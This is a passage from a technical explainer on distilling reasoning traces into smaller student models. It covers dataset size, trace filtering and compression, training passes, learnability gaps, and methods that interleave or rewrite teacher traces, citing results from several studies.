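A small transformer that copies a large one satisfies some of the assumptions behind the length-independent results. It uses the same parameters at every step, and the total score is bounded if only the final answer counts. Realizability is the assumption most likely to fail, as the wide gap between R1 and DeepSeek's 1.5B student suggests.

Filtering the traces can make realizability even less plausible. When a laboratory keeps only correct traces, the policy to copy gives each token the probability

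$$p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \times \frac{\text{teacher's chance of success after } y_t}{\text{teacher's chance of success before } y_t}$$

Suppose the teacher chooses evenly between two methods, one of which works 90% of the time and the other 10%. After filtering out the failures, 90% of the traces use the better method. The teacher chose at random, but to copy these frequencies on new problems, the student has to recognise which method is likely to work. The filtered policy is more accurate than the teacher's, but it may also be harder to represent. But because every filtered trace succeeds, $\sigma^2$ is zero, and a student that could represent the policy would learn it at the faster rate.

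The teacher is rarely deterministic, so even a perfect copy would almost never reproduce a given long trace, and the exact-trace results don't apply directly. A laboratory can make the teacher deterministic by always taking its most probable next token, but the student then loses the variety that gives it good coverage.

Training doesn't find the policy with the lowest possible loss. Foster and colleagues show that with log loss, stopping within a small amount of the minimum raises regret by about that amount times $R$, regardless of the trace's length. But that amount is the total over a trace, so an excess of 0.0001 nats per token becomes a full nat over 10,000 tokens, which is enough to make the guarantee useless.

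The lower bounds describe the worst case, in which mistakes are permanent and the available policies are badly matched to the task, so they don't prove that a small student must fail on long traces. A student that has learned to check its work may recover from most of its errors, and measuring individual steps can show how often it does.

A laboratory can estimate how many of a student's failures come from limited data by training on different numbers of traces. Suppose a student fails on 30% of long problems after 100,000 traces, 22% after 200,000 and 18% after 400,000. These figures fit a constant 14% plus a part that halves each time the data doubles. At that rate, 800,000 traces would bring the failure rate to 16%, and no number of similar traces would bring it below 14%. Reducing it further would require a larger student, different traces or a different training method.

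## Choosing how many problems and which traces

A laboratory building a training set must decide how many problems to include, how many traces to collect for each, which traces to discard, how long a trace may be and how many times to train on the set. Each choice changes which of the teacher's behaviours the student is trained on, so even a million traces can contain very little of what the teacher does on hard problems.

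### How many problems

Published advice ranges from about 1,000 problems to more than a million. The case for small sets rests mainly on LIMO and s1, two 2025 datasets whose makers hand-picked around 1,000 difficult problems and good traces for them. *NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad et al., 2025) reports that training on this many examples was enough to raise a student model's mathematics scores drastically.

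Li and colleagues tested whether larger training sets give better results. They collected R1's traces for questions from a pool of 2.8 million that spans many fields, then trained Llama 8B and Qwen 7B students on sets of 1,000 to 500,000 examples. Scores kept rising with set size, even when the examples were chosen at random. The new data also gave better results than LIMO on broad tests of science and other subjects. However, some of the gain from larger sets may come from longer training, since ten passes over 1,000 examples amount to 10,000 traces, while eight passes over 500,000 amount to four million.

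Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments for *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*. Each time, they changed one step in building the data, produced 31,600 examples and trained the same 7B Qwen model on them. When they varied the size of the set, scores rose steadily from 316 examples to 31,600. The project released four datasets, and the table shows how a 7B student scored after training on each.

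| Dataset | Examples | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 12.7 | 31.8 | 27.4 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 25.3 | 44.1 | 38.8 |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 38.7 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 53.3 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

The last dataset is a fifth larger than the one before it, yet the AIME score rose by 14.6 points. Most of that gain must come from better data. Guha and colleagues chose better questions and replaced R1 with another teacher, QwQ-32B. QwQ is the weaker model on average, but in their experiments students trained on its traces scored higher, by 1.9 points when it supplied the code traces and 2.6 points when it supplied the mathematics traces.

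The results for small and large sets are compatible. LIMO and s1 show how much a student can improve with 1,000 examples, mostly in mathematics, and the larger studies show that more examples improve it further and in more subjects. A thousand traces contain plenty of examples of common habits, such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach, but few examples of rare methods. When Li and colleagues had a model label the reasoning strategies in 10,000 traces, they found a few very common strategies and many rare ones.

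Small sets are also riskier. Deng and colleagues trained a student on 1,000 problems and it got worse, possibly because the traces were too hard for it. Gains from small sets also tend to level off on the hardest problems. A thousand examples are enough for a pilot run, but a student that must replace its teacher across several subjects probably needs hundreds of thousands.

### New problems or more answers

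Once a laboratory has some problems, it can pay for new ones or ask the teacher to solve the old ones again. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, compared the two with seven datasets of R1's traces, from 36,000 examples to 2.2 million. The first four had one answer per problem. The later ones added more answers, and the largest had 383,000 problems with nearly six answers each on average. Liu and colleagues trained a 7B model on each set and fitted the equation

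$$z = a \log_2 x + b \log_2 y + c$$

where $z$ is average accuracy on four mathematics and programming tests, $x$ is the number of problems and $y$ the number of answers per problem. They rescaled both logarithms to have a standard deviation of one, and found $a = 4.8$ and $b = 2.6$. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of problems therefore went with a gain of 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 for answers per problem.

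These figures probably overstate the advantage of new problems. Across the seven sets, the number of problems grew about elevenfold and the number of answers per problem about sixfold, so one standard deviation is probably a bigger increase for problems than for answers. The fit also has three constants estimated from only seven points. Extra answers clearly helped in the most direct comparison. The two largest sets had similar problems, but one had nearly twice as many answers to each, and the student trained on it scored 49.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 41.3% for the other student.

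Guha and colleagues held the total at 31,600 examples and varied the number of answers per question. With 16 answers per question, a set this size has only 1,975 questions. In science, with duplicate questions removed, student models averaged 35.0% with one answer per question, 35.8% with four and 36.2% with 16, with standard errors of about half a point. In mathematics, four answers did best and 16 came second. In these tests, at least at this scale, using more questions was no better than using more answers per question.

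An average score can miss what a set with few problems leaves out. Suppose one problem in 10,000 is of an unusual type. A random set of 31,600 problems has a 4% chance of containing none, while a set of 1,975 has an 82% chance. Extra answers to the same problem are better for capturing the teacher's less common choices. If the teacher uses some method in a tenth of its attempts, 16 answers have an 81% chance of including it, while a single answer has a 10% chance. A laboratory should therefore add problems if it is worried about unfamiliar types, and add answers if it wants the student to learn several ways of solving the same problem. Liu and colleagues note that new problems become harder to find as a collection grows, and recommend extra answers at that point.

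The quality of new problems also matters. Guha and colleagues compared 27 sources of programming questions and found that changing only the source changed the student's average score by up to 17.2 points. The student averaged 41.3% when trained on a mix of the two best sources and 36.4% when trained on a mix of the best 16. Their benchmarks consist of contest problems and exam questions, so the scores would not show whether the wider mix helped with less conventional problems.

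### What a correctness filter changes

Discarding wrong answers favours the teacher's more successful methods on each problem. It also favours easy problems over hard ones, because the teacher gets more of them right.

Suppose a collection has 100 easy problems, which the teacher solves 95% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which it solves 10% of the time. One attempt at each gives about 95 correct traces for the easy problems and 10 for the hard ones. Hard problems were half of the collection, but they make up only 9.5% of the training set. More attempts help only if the laboratory also limits how many traces it keeps for each problem:

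| Rule | Easy traces | Hard traces | Share that are hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, keep it if correct | 95 | 10 | 9.5% |
| Eight attempts, keep every correct trace | 760 | 80 | 9.5% |
| Eight attempts, keep one correct trace | 100 | 57 | 36% |
| 32 attempts, keep one correct trace | 100 | 97 | 49% |

A problem that the teacher solves with probability $s$ on each attempt stays in the set with probability $1-(1-s)^k$ after $k$ attempts. A laboratory can stop working on a problem at the first correct trace, so the third rule takes about 675 attempts in total, compared with 200 for the first. Most of the extra attempts go to hard problems.

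Keeping only correct traces excludes every problem the teacher never solves, however many attempts it gets. The student then gets no example of how the teacher behaves on such problems, such as whether it admits doubt or how long it tries before stopping. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) retried each question up to a fixed number of times and kept only correct traces. With their larger teacher, a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, this filter removed 4 of 420 questions (1%) from the easy arithmetic set MultiArith and 63 of 198 (32%) from the harder GPQA Diamond.

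Retries can also let bad reasoning through. On a question with four options, a teacher that guesses at random has a 25% chance of passing the check on one attempt and a 90% chance of passing at least once in eight. If the teacher gets a multiple-choice question right only after many failures, someone should read the trace before using it. Lucky guesses are much less common on questions with numerical answers.

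The evidence that filtering answers improves a student is weak. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers, applied one of several filters and trained on 31,600 of those that passed. In mathematics, a random half gave an average benchmark score of 41.6%. Keeping only answers that a GPT model judged correct gave 40.0%, and keeping the shortest gave 41.1%. In code and science, some filters beat a random half but did no better than training on all 63,200 answers. This may be because the filters removed hard problems along with wrong answers. The GPT judge may also have rejected good answers, so the result is weaker evidence about exact checks, such as comparing a number with a known solution.

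Choosing harder questions worked better. Guha and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the difficulty of programming questions and kept the hardest. For mathematics and science, they kept the questions to which a model gave the longest answers. The best of these filters improved on a random choice of questions by 4% in mathematics and 6% in code. Li and colleagues also found that difficult examples with varied strategies taught more per example than random ones. One of their methods keeps a trace of $l$ tokens with probability

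$$\left(\frac{l}{5000}\right)^{2.5}$$

so a 5,000-token trace always stays, a 2,500-token trace stays 18% of the time and a 1,000-token trace 2% of the time. Liu and colleagues similarly dropped a random part of their simpler problems, because many of R1's answers ran to 2,000 tokens or less. Rules like these counteract the correctness filter's preference for easy problems.

### How long the traces should be

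A length limit also removes hard problems, since they usually need longer traces. Li and colleagues trained only on traces that finished within 16,384 tokens. Suppose such a limit excludes 40% of the correct traces for hard problems and none for easy problems. The share of hard problems in the example with eight attempts then falls from 36% to about 25%.

A laboratory can shorten long traces instead of dropping them. To find out what students lose from this, Griot and colleagues collected about 280,000 correct traces from each of two teachers and asked two other models to rewrite them, keeping the essential steps, the key insights and the final answer. These instructions leave little room for abandoned attempts and repeated checks. The rewritten traces averaged 9% to 21% of the original length. Griot and colleagues then trained four students, with 0.8 to 20 billion parameters, for one pass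 over each version.

Compressing the traces made training 2.0 to 7.6 times faster and the students' reasoning 3 to 19 times shorter. But the full traces gave the highest overall accuracy in all 14 combinations of teacher, student and training method. For example, with full fine-tuning on the Qwen teacher's traces, a 9B student scored 86.6% after training on the full traces, and 83.4% and 81.7% after training on the two compressed versions.

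Compressing the traces lowered scores most in medicine, by 4.7 to 8.5 points for the larger students, and least in science, by 1.4 to 4.0. Griot and colleagues suggest that medical traces are dense with facts such as drug names and doses, so a summary is more likely to lose something important. The 8B Llama student was an exception in mathematics, where it did better with compressed traces. After training on the Qwen teacher's full traces, it hit the 8,192-token output limit before answering 6% to 15% of all test questions, most often during long symbolic derivations.

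Compression cut the most text from the traces for the hardest questions. It left 5% to 9% of the Qwen teacher's reasoning on GPQA Diamond, compared with 13% to 25% on MultiArith. Some of the missing text was surely repetition, but it may also have included examples of how to recover from a wrong turn. The students' tests didn't include GPQA Diamond or contest mathematics, so scores on hard problems may fall by more than the few points measured.

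Cutting a trace off partway is usually a worse way to save tokens than rewriting it to be shorter. Griot and colleagues cut the original traces to the length of the shorter compressed version and attached the correct final answer. The 8B student did clearly worse when trained on these than when trained on rewritten traces. The 9B and 20B students did about as well as when trained on the more heavily compressed version, but wrote longer reasoning.

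In its November 2026 experiment, OpenAI compared training on exact reasoning traces with training on summaries. A teacher of the same class as GPT-6 Astra worked on programming and defensive security tasks. Two copies of one student then trained on its work, one with the full reasoning and the other with the summaries users see, and both received a small amount of RL. The scores below are from two security tests, as reported in the Japanese news article *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

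| Test and stage | Reasoning allowance (tokens) | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before RL | about 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after RL | about 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench, after RL | about 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before RL | about 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after RL | about 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |

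Exact traces worked better when the student had enough tokens to reason at length, and summaries worked better when it didn't. With the smaller allowance, a student that has learned to reason at length probably runs out of tokens, as the 8B Llama student did in mathematics. The length of the training traces should therefore suit the number of tokens the student will have when it is used. OpenAI tested only one starting model and plans to test other students and training methods. It also has a commercial interest in the result, because it hides its models' reasoning.

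Summaries are still much better than no reasoning. Kopiczko and colleagues trained a 4B student on the actions of an open teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, without the reasoning. Success on AppWorld rose from 7% to 18%, and to 35% when they added short summaries of the reasoning. Training on answers alone went worse for Griot and colleagues, whose 9B student scored 55.0% after full fine-tuning, with almost all of its outputs running to the token limit. Kopiczko and colleagues added a penalty that kept the student close to its original behaviour on its own text, which may explain why their students avoided a similar collapse.

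A training set can also mix full traces with examples that contain only the final response. Li and colleagues gave the student R1's full trace on questions where R1 and a model without long reasoning disagreed, and only the final response on the rest. The student could then adjust the length of its reasoning to the question, and it had a better trade-off between accuracy and compute.

### How many passes over the data

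Students trained on reasoning traces seem to benefit from more passes over the data than developers might expect. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with their two largest datasets, accuracy rose from the first pass to the fifth and levelled off between the fifth and sixth, even though one dataset had nearly twice as many answers per problem.

By the fifth pass, a student has started to fit its training traces very closely, which normally counts as overfitting. Liu and colleagues suggest that it helps here because the prefixes a student sees in training differ from those it sees in use. A closer fit may delay the point at which the student first strays from the kind of text it was trained on. They didn't test this explanation separately, and the student may simply need several passes to learn long traces.

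There is no single best number of passes over the training data. DeepSeek made two or three passes over 800,000 examples, while Li and colleagues made ten over their smallest sets and eight over their largest. The safest approach is to save the model after each pass and stop when its accuracy on new problems stops rising. Loss on new text is a poor guide to when to stop, because it can rise even when the failure rate barely changes, as it did for Guo and colleagues. More passes don't add anything that was missing from the data, so if accuracy has levelled off after five, money for further training is better spent on new problems or new answers.

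### Signs of a badly chosen set

Some faults show up before training, in the counts of what the filters removed. Others appear only in the student's results.

| Sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems are much rarer after filtering | The teacher seldom solves them, or their traces exceed the length limit | Count the problems lost at each level of difficulty and at each filter |
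| The student often reaches its token limit without answering | The traces are too long for its allowance, or training has damaged its ability to stop | Count unfinished outputs, then test again with a higher limit |
| Training loss is low but accuracy is poor | The traces lack reasoning that the student needs | Compare with a student trained on full traces |
| A carefully selected set does no better than a random one | The selection rule doesn't pick out useful examples | Train on a random set of the same size |
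| Doubling the data adds almost nothing | The new examples are too similar to the old ones | Add a new type of problem and test on it |
| Scores are high only on familiar tests | The set is too narrow, or contains test questions | Search for overlaps and use tests that played no part in the choices |

Training loss is especially unreliable for comparing sets that contain different kinds of text. In Griot and colleagues' experiments, the cut-off traces always had a lower final loss than the shorter rewritten ones, but usually led to lower accuracy. The 9B student had a loss of 0.289 on bare answers and 0.314 on full traces, but it was far less accurate when trained on bare answers. Short or simple text is easier to predict, whether or not it teaches the student anything.

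An unfinished output doesn't always mean the traces were too long. Griot and colleagues' smallest student failed to stop on 23% of questions after full fine-tuning on one compressed set, although its typical output was short. Training a small number of added weights instead avoided the problem.

Many differences between datasets are only a few points, so comparisons need enough repeated runs to detect them. Liu and colleagues report that a model's average score on AIME 2024 has a standard deviation of 1.8 points with 16 runs and 0.7 with 64. The difference between two students' averages then has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points with 16 runs and 1.0 with 64, so a two-point lead after 16 runs is weak evidence that one dataset is better. Even 64 runs don't remove the uncertainty from testing on only 30 problems.

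Developers can also choose data that suits their benchmarks too well. Liu and colleagues removed every training example that shared nine consecutive words with a test question. Guha and colleagues went further and held back four tests until they had made all their choices. On one of these, the HMMT contest, their final student scored 42.7%, compared with 2.0% for the original model. On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, it scored 10.2%, slightly below the original model's 12.7%.

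## Choosing traces the student is able to learn

A correct, varied set of traces can still contain reasoning that a particular student can't learn. The student may be too small to represent the teacher's behaviour, or it may be able to represent that behaviour but not learn it through training.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) gives an example in which the obstacle is how the model is trained. The model has to write out the path through a graph from a start to a given goal. The first step is hard to choose because it depends on the whole path. Every later step is easy during training because the prefix contains the correct path so far, and the model only has to follow the next edge. Every training example includes the correct first step, but learning to find it could mean searching a space of algorithms that grows exponentially with the path's length. Some of the models did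 learn this kind of planning when they trained without seeing the earlier correct tokens, so they were able to represent it.

### How a limited student mixes two methods

A student that can't represent its teacher may write things that the teacher never would. Suppose a teacher finds the area of a region by integrating in Cartesian coordinates in half of its traces and polar coordinates in the other half. Much later in the trace, it writes the area element, which is $dx\,dy$ in Cartesian coordinates and $r\,dr\,d\theta$ in polar ones. Suppose also that the student can't carry the first choice forward to the later step, so it can learn only how often each option appears at each place. If it chooses the Cartesian option with probability $a$ at the first place and $b$ at the second, its average log loss is

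$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(\log a + \log b) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\log(1-a) + \log(1-b)\big)$$

This is smallest when $a$ and $b$ are both one half.

| Coordinates | Area element | Teacher | Student after SFT | Student with one method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartesian | $dx\,dy$ | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Polar | $r\,dr\,d\theta$ | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Cartesian | $r\,dr\,d\theta$ | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Polar | $dx\,dy$ | 0% | 25% | 0% |

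Half of the student's traces now contain an error that the teacher never makes. The student's forward KL divergence from the teacher is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. A student that always used Cartesian coordinates would make no errors, but its forward KL would be infinite. Reverse KL gives the opposite ranking, with 0.69 nats for the Cartesian-only student and infinity for the one that mixes methods.

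Changing the share of traces that use each method would help, though adding more traces of the same kind wouldn't. If 90% of the traces used Cartesian coordinates, the student would mix the methods in 18% of its own traces. If all of them did, it would never mix the methods, but the laboratory would have given up one of the teacher's methods to make the data learnable.

Real students can usually remember which coordinates they are using. They are more likely to fail this way when the teacher's choice depends on a calculation they can't do.

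### The learnability gap

In early 2025, researchers reported that students with 3B parameters or fewer didn't consistently benefit from long traces or large teachers, and often did better with short traces or a smaller teacher. They called this the small model learnability gap and proposed addressing it by mixing the two kinds of trace in a ratio of four to one.

Kim, Seo and Lee (2025), in *In Their Own Words*, found a similar divide between smaller and larger students when they trained three Qwen3 models on R1's traces for 1,000 hard problems. Average scores fell from 26.0% to 20.6% for the 0.6B student and from 39.3% to 34.7% for the 1.7B student, but rose from 43.1% to 45.0% for the 4B student.

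However, *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, April 2026) weakened the case for using the gap to choose teachers. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated the original experiments with the published data and code, using students with between 0.5B and 32B parameters. One experiment compared a 3B teacher with a 72B teacher on 4,539 mathematics problems. The other compared a teacher that writes short solutions with one that writes long ones, on 5,383 problems. They also measured the students' scores before training, which the original experiments had not included, and found that most students got worse whichever teacher they copied, so the original experiments had mostly compared how much each teacher harmed the students.

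The replication also cast doubt on the mixing remedy. The original code processed 20 examples per weight update for mixed traces but two for unmixed traces, so students trained on mixed traces received a tenth as many updates. When Kajitsuka and colleagues used the same number of updates for a 7B student, the large teacher's traces alone did as well as the mixture or better. Fewer updates also harmed the student less, which suggests that part of the problem was too much training on data the student didn't need. They tested this on only one student.

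They then chose 15 tasks where distillation should help from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. The teachers led the students on these tasks by more than 30 points on average. Most students improved. The smallest students learned more from the weaker 14B teacher than from the 72B teacher on 8 of the 11 tasks where training reliably helped. A similar pattern appeared on only 2 of 10 tasks when they compared the short and long teachers.

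When one teacher was much better than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's at every student size, largely because it supplied more correct traces. On a task about closing brackets, the 72B teacher solved 90 of the 150 training problems and the 14B teacher solved 49. Their students' scores differed by 18.5 points on average, but by only 3.25 when the students trained only on problems that both teachers had solved.

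Results can vary more between tasks than between teachers. On multi-step arithmetic, a 0.5B student's accuracy rose from 27% to 89% with the 72B teacher but only to 58% with the 14B teacher, the opposite of what the learnability gap predicts. On counting objects, a 7B student's accuracy fell from 82% to between 40% and 56% with every teacher. Each result comes from a single run on about 100 questions, but the differences are too large to be chance. A laboratory should therefore test the student before training it, and train it only on tasks where it is far behind the teacher.

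### Training loss and branching

Training loss can mislead when choosing a teacher, as it can when comparing datasets. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected correct traces for the same 500,000 or so mathematics problems from two teachers, an updated version of R1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They trained four students on each set of traces. The loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on R1's traces and about 0.6 on gpt-oss's, but every student had a higher average score on five mathematics tests after training on the gpt-oss traces.

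| Student | Trained on R1's traces | Trained on gpt-oss traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

Longer training didn't close the gap, and neither did raising the output limit from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens.

R1's traces had a lower average loss because they contained more routine text, such as simple arithmetic. The tokens that were hard to predict were those that set the direction of the argument, like "Perhaps" and "Another" in R1's traces or "Thus" and "Check" in those of gpt-oss. After training, a sample of these tokens had an average loss of 1.53 for R1 and 1.78 for gpt-oss, which are much closer than the overall averages.

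The two teachers also organise their reasoning differently. Li, Xi and colleagues had a language model label each step. R1 proposed a new idea in 33.3% of its steps and gpt-oss in 22.5%. After proposing an idea, R1 immediately proposed another 53% of the time, and gpt-oss did so 34% of the time. Students learned the habit, and those trained on R1's traces sometimes returned to dead ends they had already explored. When Li, Xi and colleagues deleted a random tenth of the steps from every trace and retrained, students of gpt-oss lost more accuracy than students of R1, and a few of R1's students improved. This suggests that more of R1's steps were redundant.

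Li, Xi and colleagues improved R1's data by removing the traces that branched most often. They ranked the traces by the share of reasoning steps containing words such as "Perhaps" or "Alternatively", kept those with the lowest shares, and ran the same number of training steps as before.

| Student and output limit | All traces | Least branching 90% | Least branching 50% | Longest 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
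| Qwen3-8B, 32,000 | 57.4% | 58.2% | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 32,000 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 96,000 | 54.9% | 58.5% | 55.8% | 48.4% |

Keeping the traces that branched most lowered the average in every case. Removing the longest traces, which usually belong to the hardest problems, also lowered it in every case. Branching is therefore a better reason than length to discard a trace, at least in mathematics. The filter recovers only part of the difference between the teachers, because Qwen3-8B still scored three points lower with the best filtered set than with gpt-oss.

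*From Weeks to Hours* (2026) recommends a different test based on loss. Each candidate teacher rephrases the same problems in at most 100 tokens, and the laboratory chooses the teacher whose rephrasings have the lowest loss under the untrained student. In the paper's experiments, the teachers with the lowest loss trained the best students. This is consistent with the result for R1 and gpt-oss, because a rephrased problem contains none of the routine calculation that lowers the average loss of a trace. The rephrasings can't show whether a teacher's reasoning wanders, so a laboratory should still train a small pilot student on each teacher's traces.

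### Form without substance

A student may copy its teacher's writing style without learning to reason as well as the teacher. Gudibande and colleagues raised this concern in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), after training open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the models, which had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but gained little in factual accuracy.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, looked for the same effect in reasoning models. (The first phrase in the title is a Chinese idiom about a man who tries to copy how people in another city walk and forgets how to walk.) They gave six kinds of reasoning task to 14 models, including R1, DeepSeek's six distilled students and six comparable models not trained on R1's traces. They correlated the length of each model's reasoning with the time people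 took to solve the same problems. R1's correlation was 0.64, so it tended to write more where people needed longer. The comparison models averaged 0.53 and the distilled students 0.34.

The students' reasoning was about as long as R1's overall, but they distributed it differently across problems. The distilled students matched R1 slightly less well (0.32) than the comparison models did (0.39) in which problems got more reasoning than usual, though that difference could be chance. Hu, Peng and colleagues conclude that the students copied R1's wordiness but not its ability to reason longer when a problem needs it.

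The students still averaged 90.0% accuracy, against 85.7% for the comparison models, so they had learned more than a style. Human response time is also only an indirect measure of how hard a problem is for a language model. The study is good evidence that the students failed to copy how R1 allocates its effort, but it only weakly supports the claim that they didn't learn to reason.

The evidence is less favourable for very small students. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) made a series of teachers by blending the weights of a long-reasoning model and a short-answer model in different proportions. Students of 0.5B to 1B parameters closely followed each teacher's use of words like "wait", but scored lower than before training in 41 of 54 teacher-student pairs. Many got worse even with the short-answer teacher, so long traces can't be the only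 cause.

Kim, Jung and colleagues also found that a small set of directions in the weight changes accounted for much of the thinking style. Deleting these directions removed at least 90% of the reflective words and left short, complete solutions. But no edit raised average accuracy above the untrained student's. The experiment may understate what long reasoning can teach, because the short-answer teacher could solve every training problem.

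### Evidence that form is useful

A student model can benefit from copying the form of a reasoning trace even when the content is wrong. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B Qwen mathematics model on ten worked examples, then damaged the examples in various ways. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Ten training examples | Average score |
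|---|---|
| No training | 37.8% |
| Correct solutions | 64.0% |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 62.6% |
| Solutions with steps disrupted | 52.4% |
| Solutions with garbled characters | 51.6% |
| Solutions to other problems | 46.7% |
| Answers only | 8.3% |

Ten examples can teach a model to work step by step and present its answer as the test expects, which lets it use skills it already has from pretraining, but they can't teach it much mathematics. Correct content still matters, since the average score fell by more than 17 points when problems were paired with solutions to other problems. Yang, Huang and colleagues also found that the benefit of format levels off quickly as examples are added, and that weaker models gain little from it.

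*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) separates a teacher's reasoning patterns from its knowledge by training a student only on questions that its base model could already answer. The student's accuracy rose substantially, although the traces probably contained little that was new to it.

These results are compatible with the failures of very small students. The form of a trace helps a student that already has the necessary skills but doesn't use them reliably. A student without those skills writes "wait" in the right places but can't continue with useful reasoning. A laboratory can tell which case applies by giving the student many attempts at each problem before training it on the traces. If the student sometimes succeeds, a few well-formed traces may be enough to make it succeed more often, but if it never does, it has to learn something new from them.

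### Interleaving the teacher and the student

Some methods adapt the traces to the student. The simplest way is to select among them. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) samples several traces from the teacher and keeps correct ones that the student could plausibly have written.

Kim, Seo and Lee have the two models write each trace together. At each step the teacher proposes a token, which goes into the trace if the student gives it a probability of at least 1%. Otherwise the student samples a token of its own, and the teacher continues from there. The models attempt each problem up to 16 times, and the researchers keep a correct trace. They first called the method reverse speculative decoding, then renamed it Interleaved-Policy Distillation in a later version of the paper, *Reasoning Traces Tailored for Small Models*.

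For a threshold $\tau$, the probability that token $k$ enters the trace is

$$p_T(k)\,\mathbf{1}[q_\theta(k) \ge \tau] \;+\; \rho\, q_\theta(k)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\rho$ is the teacher's total probability on tokens that the student would reject. Suppose the teacher continues with "alternatively" one time in ten and the student gives that word a probability of 0.5%. Then $\rho$ is 0.1 and "alternatively" enters the trace with probability $0.1 \times 0.005$, or 0.05%. The teacher's choice has become 200 times rarer.

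The table shows average scores on four benchmarks for the 0.6B student. The teacher for the interleaved traces was a 7B model.

| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| R1's | 20.6% |
| The 7B teacher's | 20.3% |
| The student's own correct traces | 25.8% |
| Interleaved, 1% threshold | 27.2% |
| Interleaved, 0.3% threshold | 24.5% |

The student replaced only 0.64% of the teacher's tokens, but this turned a loss of more than five points into a gain of about one. The later version reports a larger gain, from 24.55 to 29.72 on average over seven benchmarks. In that version, replacing unlikely tokens while the trace was being written worked better than discarding unsuitable traces or ignoring the unlikely tokens during training.

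Interleaving fails on some problems that the teacher can solve alone. The 7B teacher solved 234 of the 1,000 problems by itself, but the pair solved only 180 of those. For the rest, Kim, Seo and Lee trained on just the first 128 tokens of failed attempts. The traces also transfer poorly to other models. Five of six did worse after training on traces made with the 0.6B student. A 1.7B student fell from 39.3% to 34.8% with them, but rose to 41.8% with traces made for it. A second round of interleaving with the trained student made that student worse.

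Unlikely tokens may not always be an obstacle. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) finds that many of them are self-talk such as "hmm" and "wait". Because students learn most from surprising tokens, it proposes rewriting these passages to make a model harder to copy. If that works, the same tokens help students large enough to learn from them, which would fit the 4B student's improvement from training on R1's unaltered traces.

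### Rewriting the teacher's traces

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, rewrite finished traces instead, with a method called CARD. A judge model looks for failed steps, which are steps on a path the teacher later abandoned, and a second model rewrites only the traces that contain them. The second model is trained with RL, which rewards text to which the student assigns high probability and that leads the student to the same answer. A rewrite that still contains a failed step gets no reward.

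In the main experiment, 8,819 of 30,000 R1 traces contained failed steps. The table shows a 7B Qwen student's average scores on six mathematics tests and two general tests.

| Training traces | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 70.0% |
| R1's, unaltered | 51.8% | 56.3% |
| Traces with failed steps replaced by other R1 traces | 52.7% | 57.6% |
| Traces with failed steps replaced by a smaller model's traces | 51.5% | 70.5% |
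| Traces with failed steps rewritten by CARD | 54.2% | 71.1% |

CARD gained about 2.4 points in mathematics over unaltered traces, and Llama students of 1B and 3B gained about the same. Most of the 14.7-point difference on general tests doesn't depend on rewriting, because traces from the smaller model, which had never seen R1's reasoning, protected the student's general ability almost as well. Familiar text in the training set seems to be enough to protect that ability.

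Rewriting can fail if it breaks the argument. Luo, Mao and colleagues also took the traces with failed steps and deleted the 30% of tokens that seemed least important, and the student's mathematics score returned to its level before training. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar failure and suggests that compression can cause it by removing useful self-corrections and leaving steps that no longer follow from one another.

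Some methods discard the teacher's reasoning and keep its answers. *TraceForge* (2026) pairs a strong teacher's answers with new reasoning in the style of the student's own model family. Training on this reasoning instead of the teacher's own raised scores by 3.7 points on the programming test HumanEval+ and 7.1 on MBPP+. When the answers came from a second teacher, students scored about 60% on both tests with this reasoning, but below 7% with generic-sounding reasoning from another model. A score that low suggests the generic traces damaged the student.

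*The Quality-Utility Paradox* also finds that small models learn more from their own correct traces than from versions that a stronger model has improved, even though reward models rate the improved versions higher. But a student may gain nothing from its own traces, as the 0.6B student's results show.

### What each method gives up

| Method | Access to the teacher | What the student no longer sees |
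|---|---|---|
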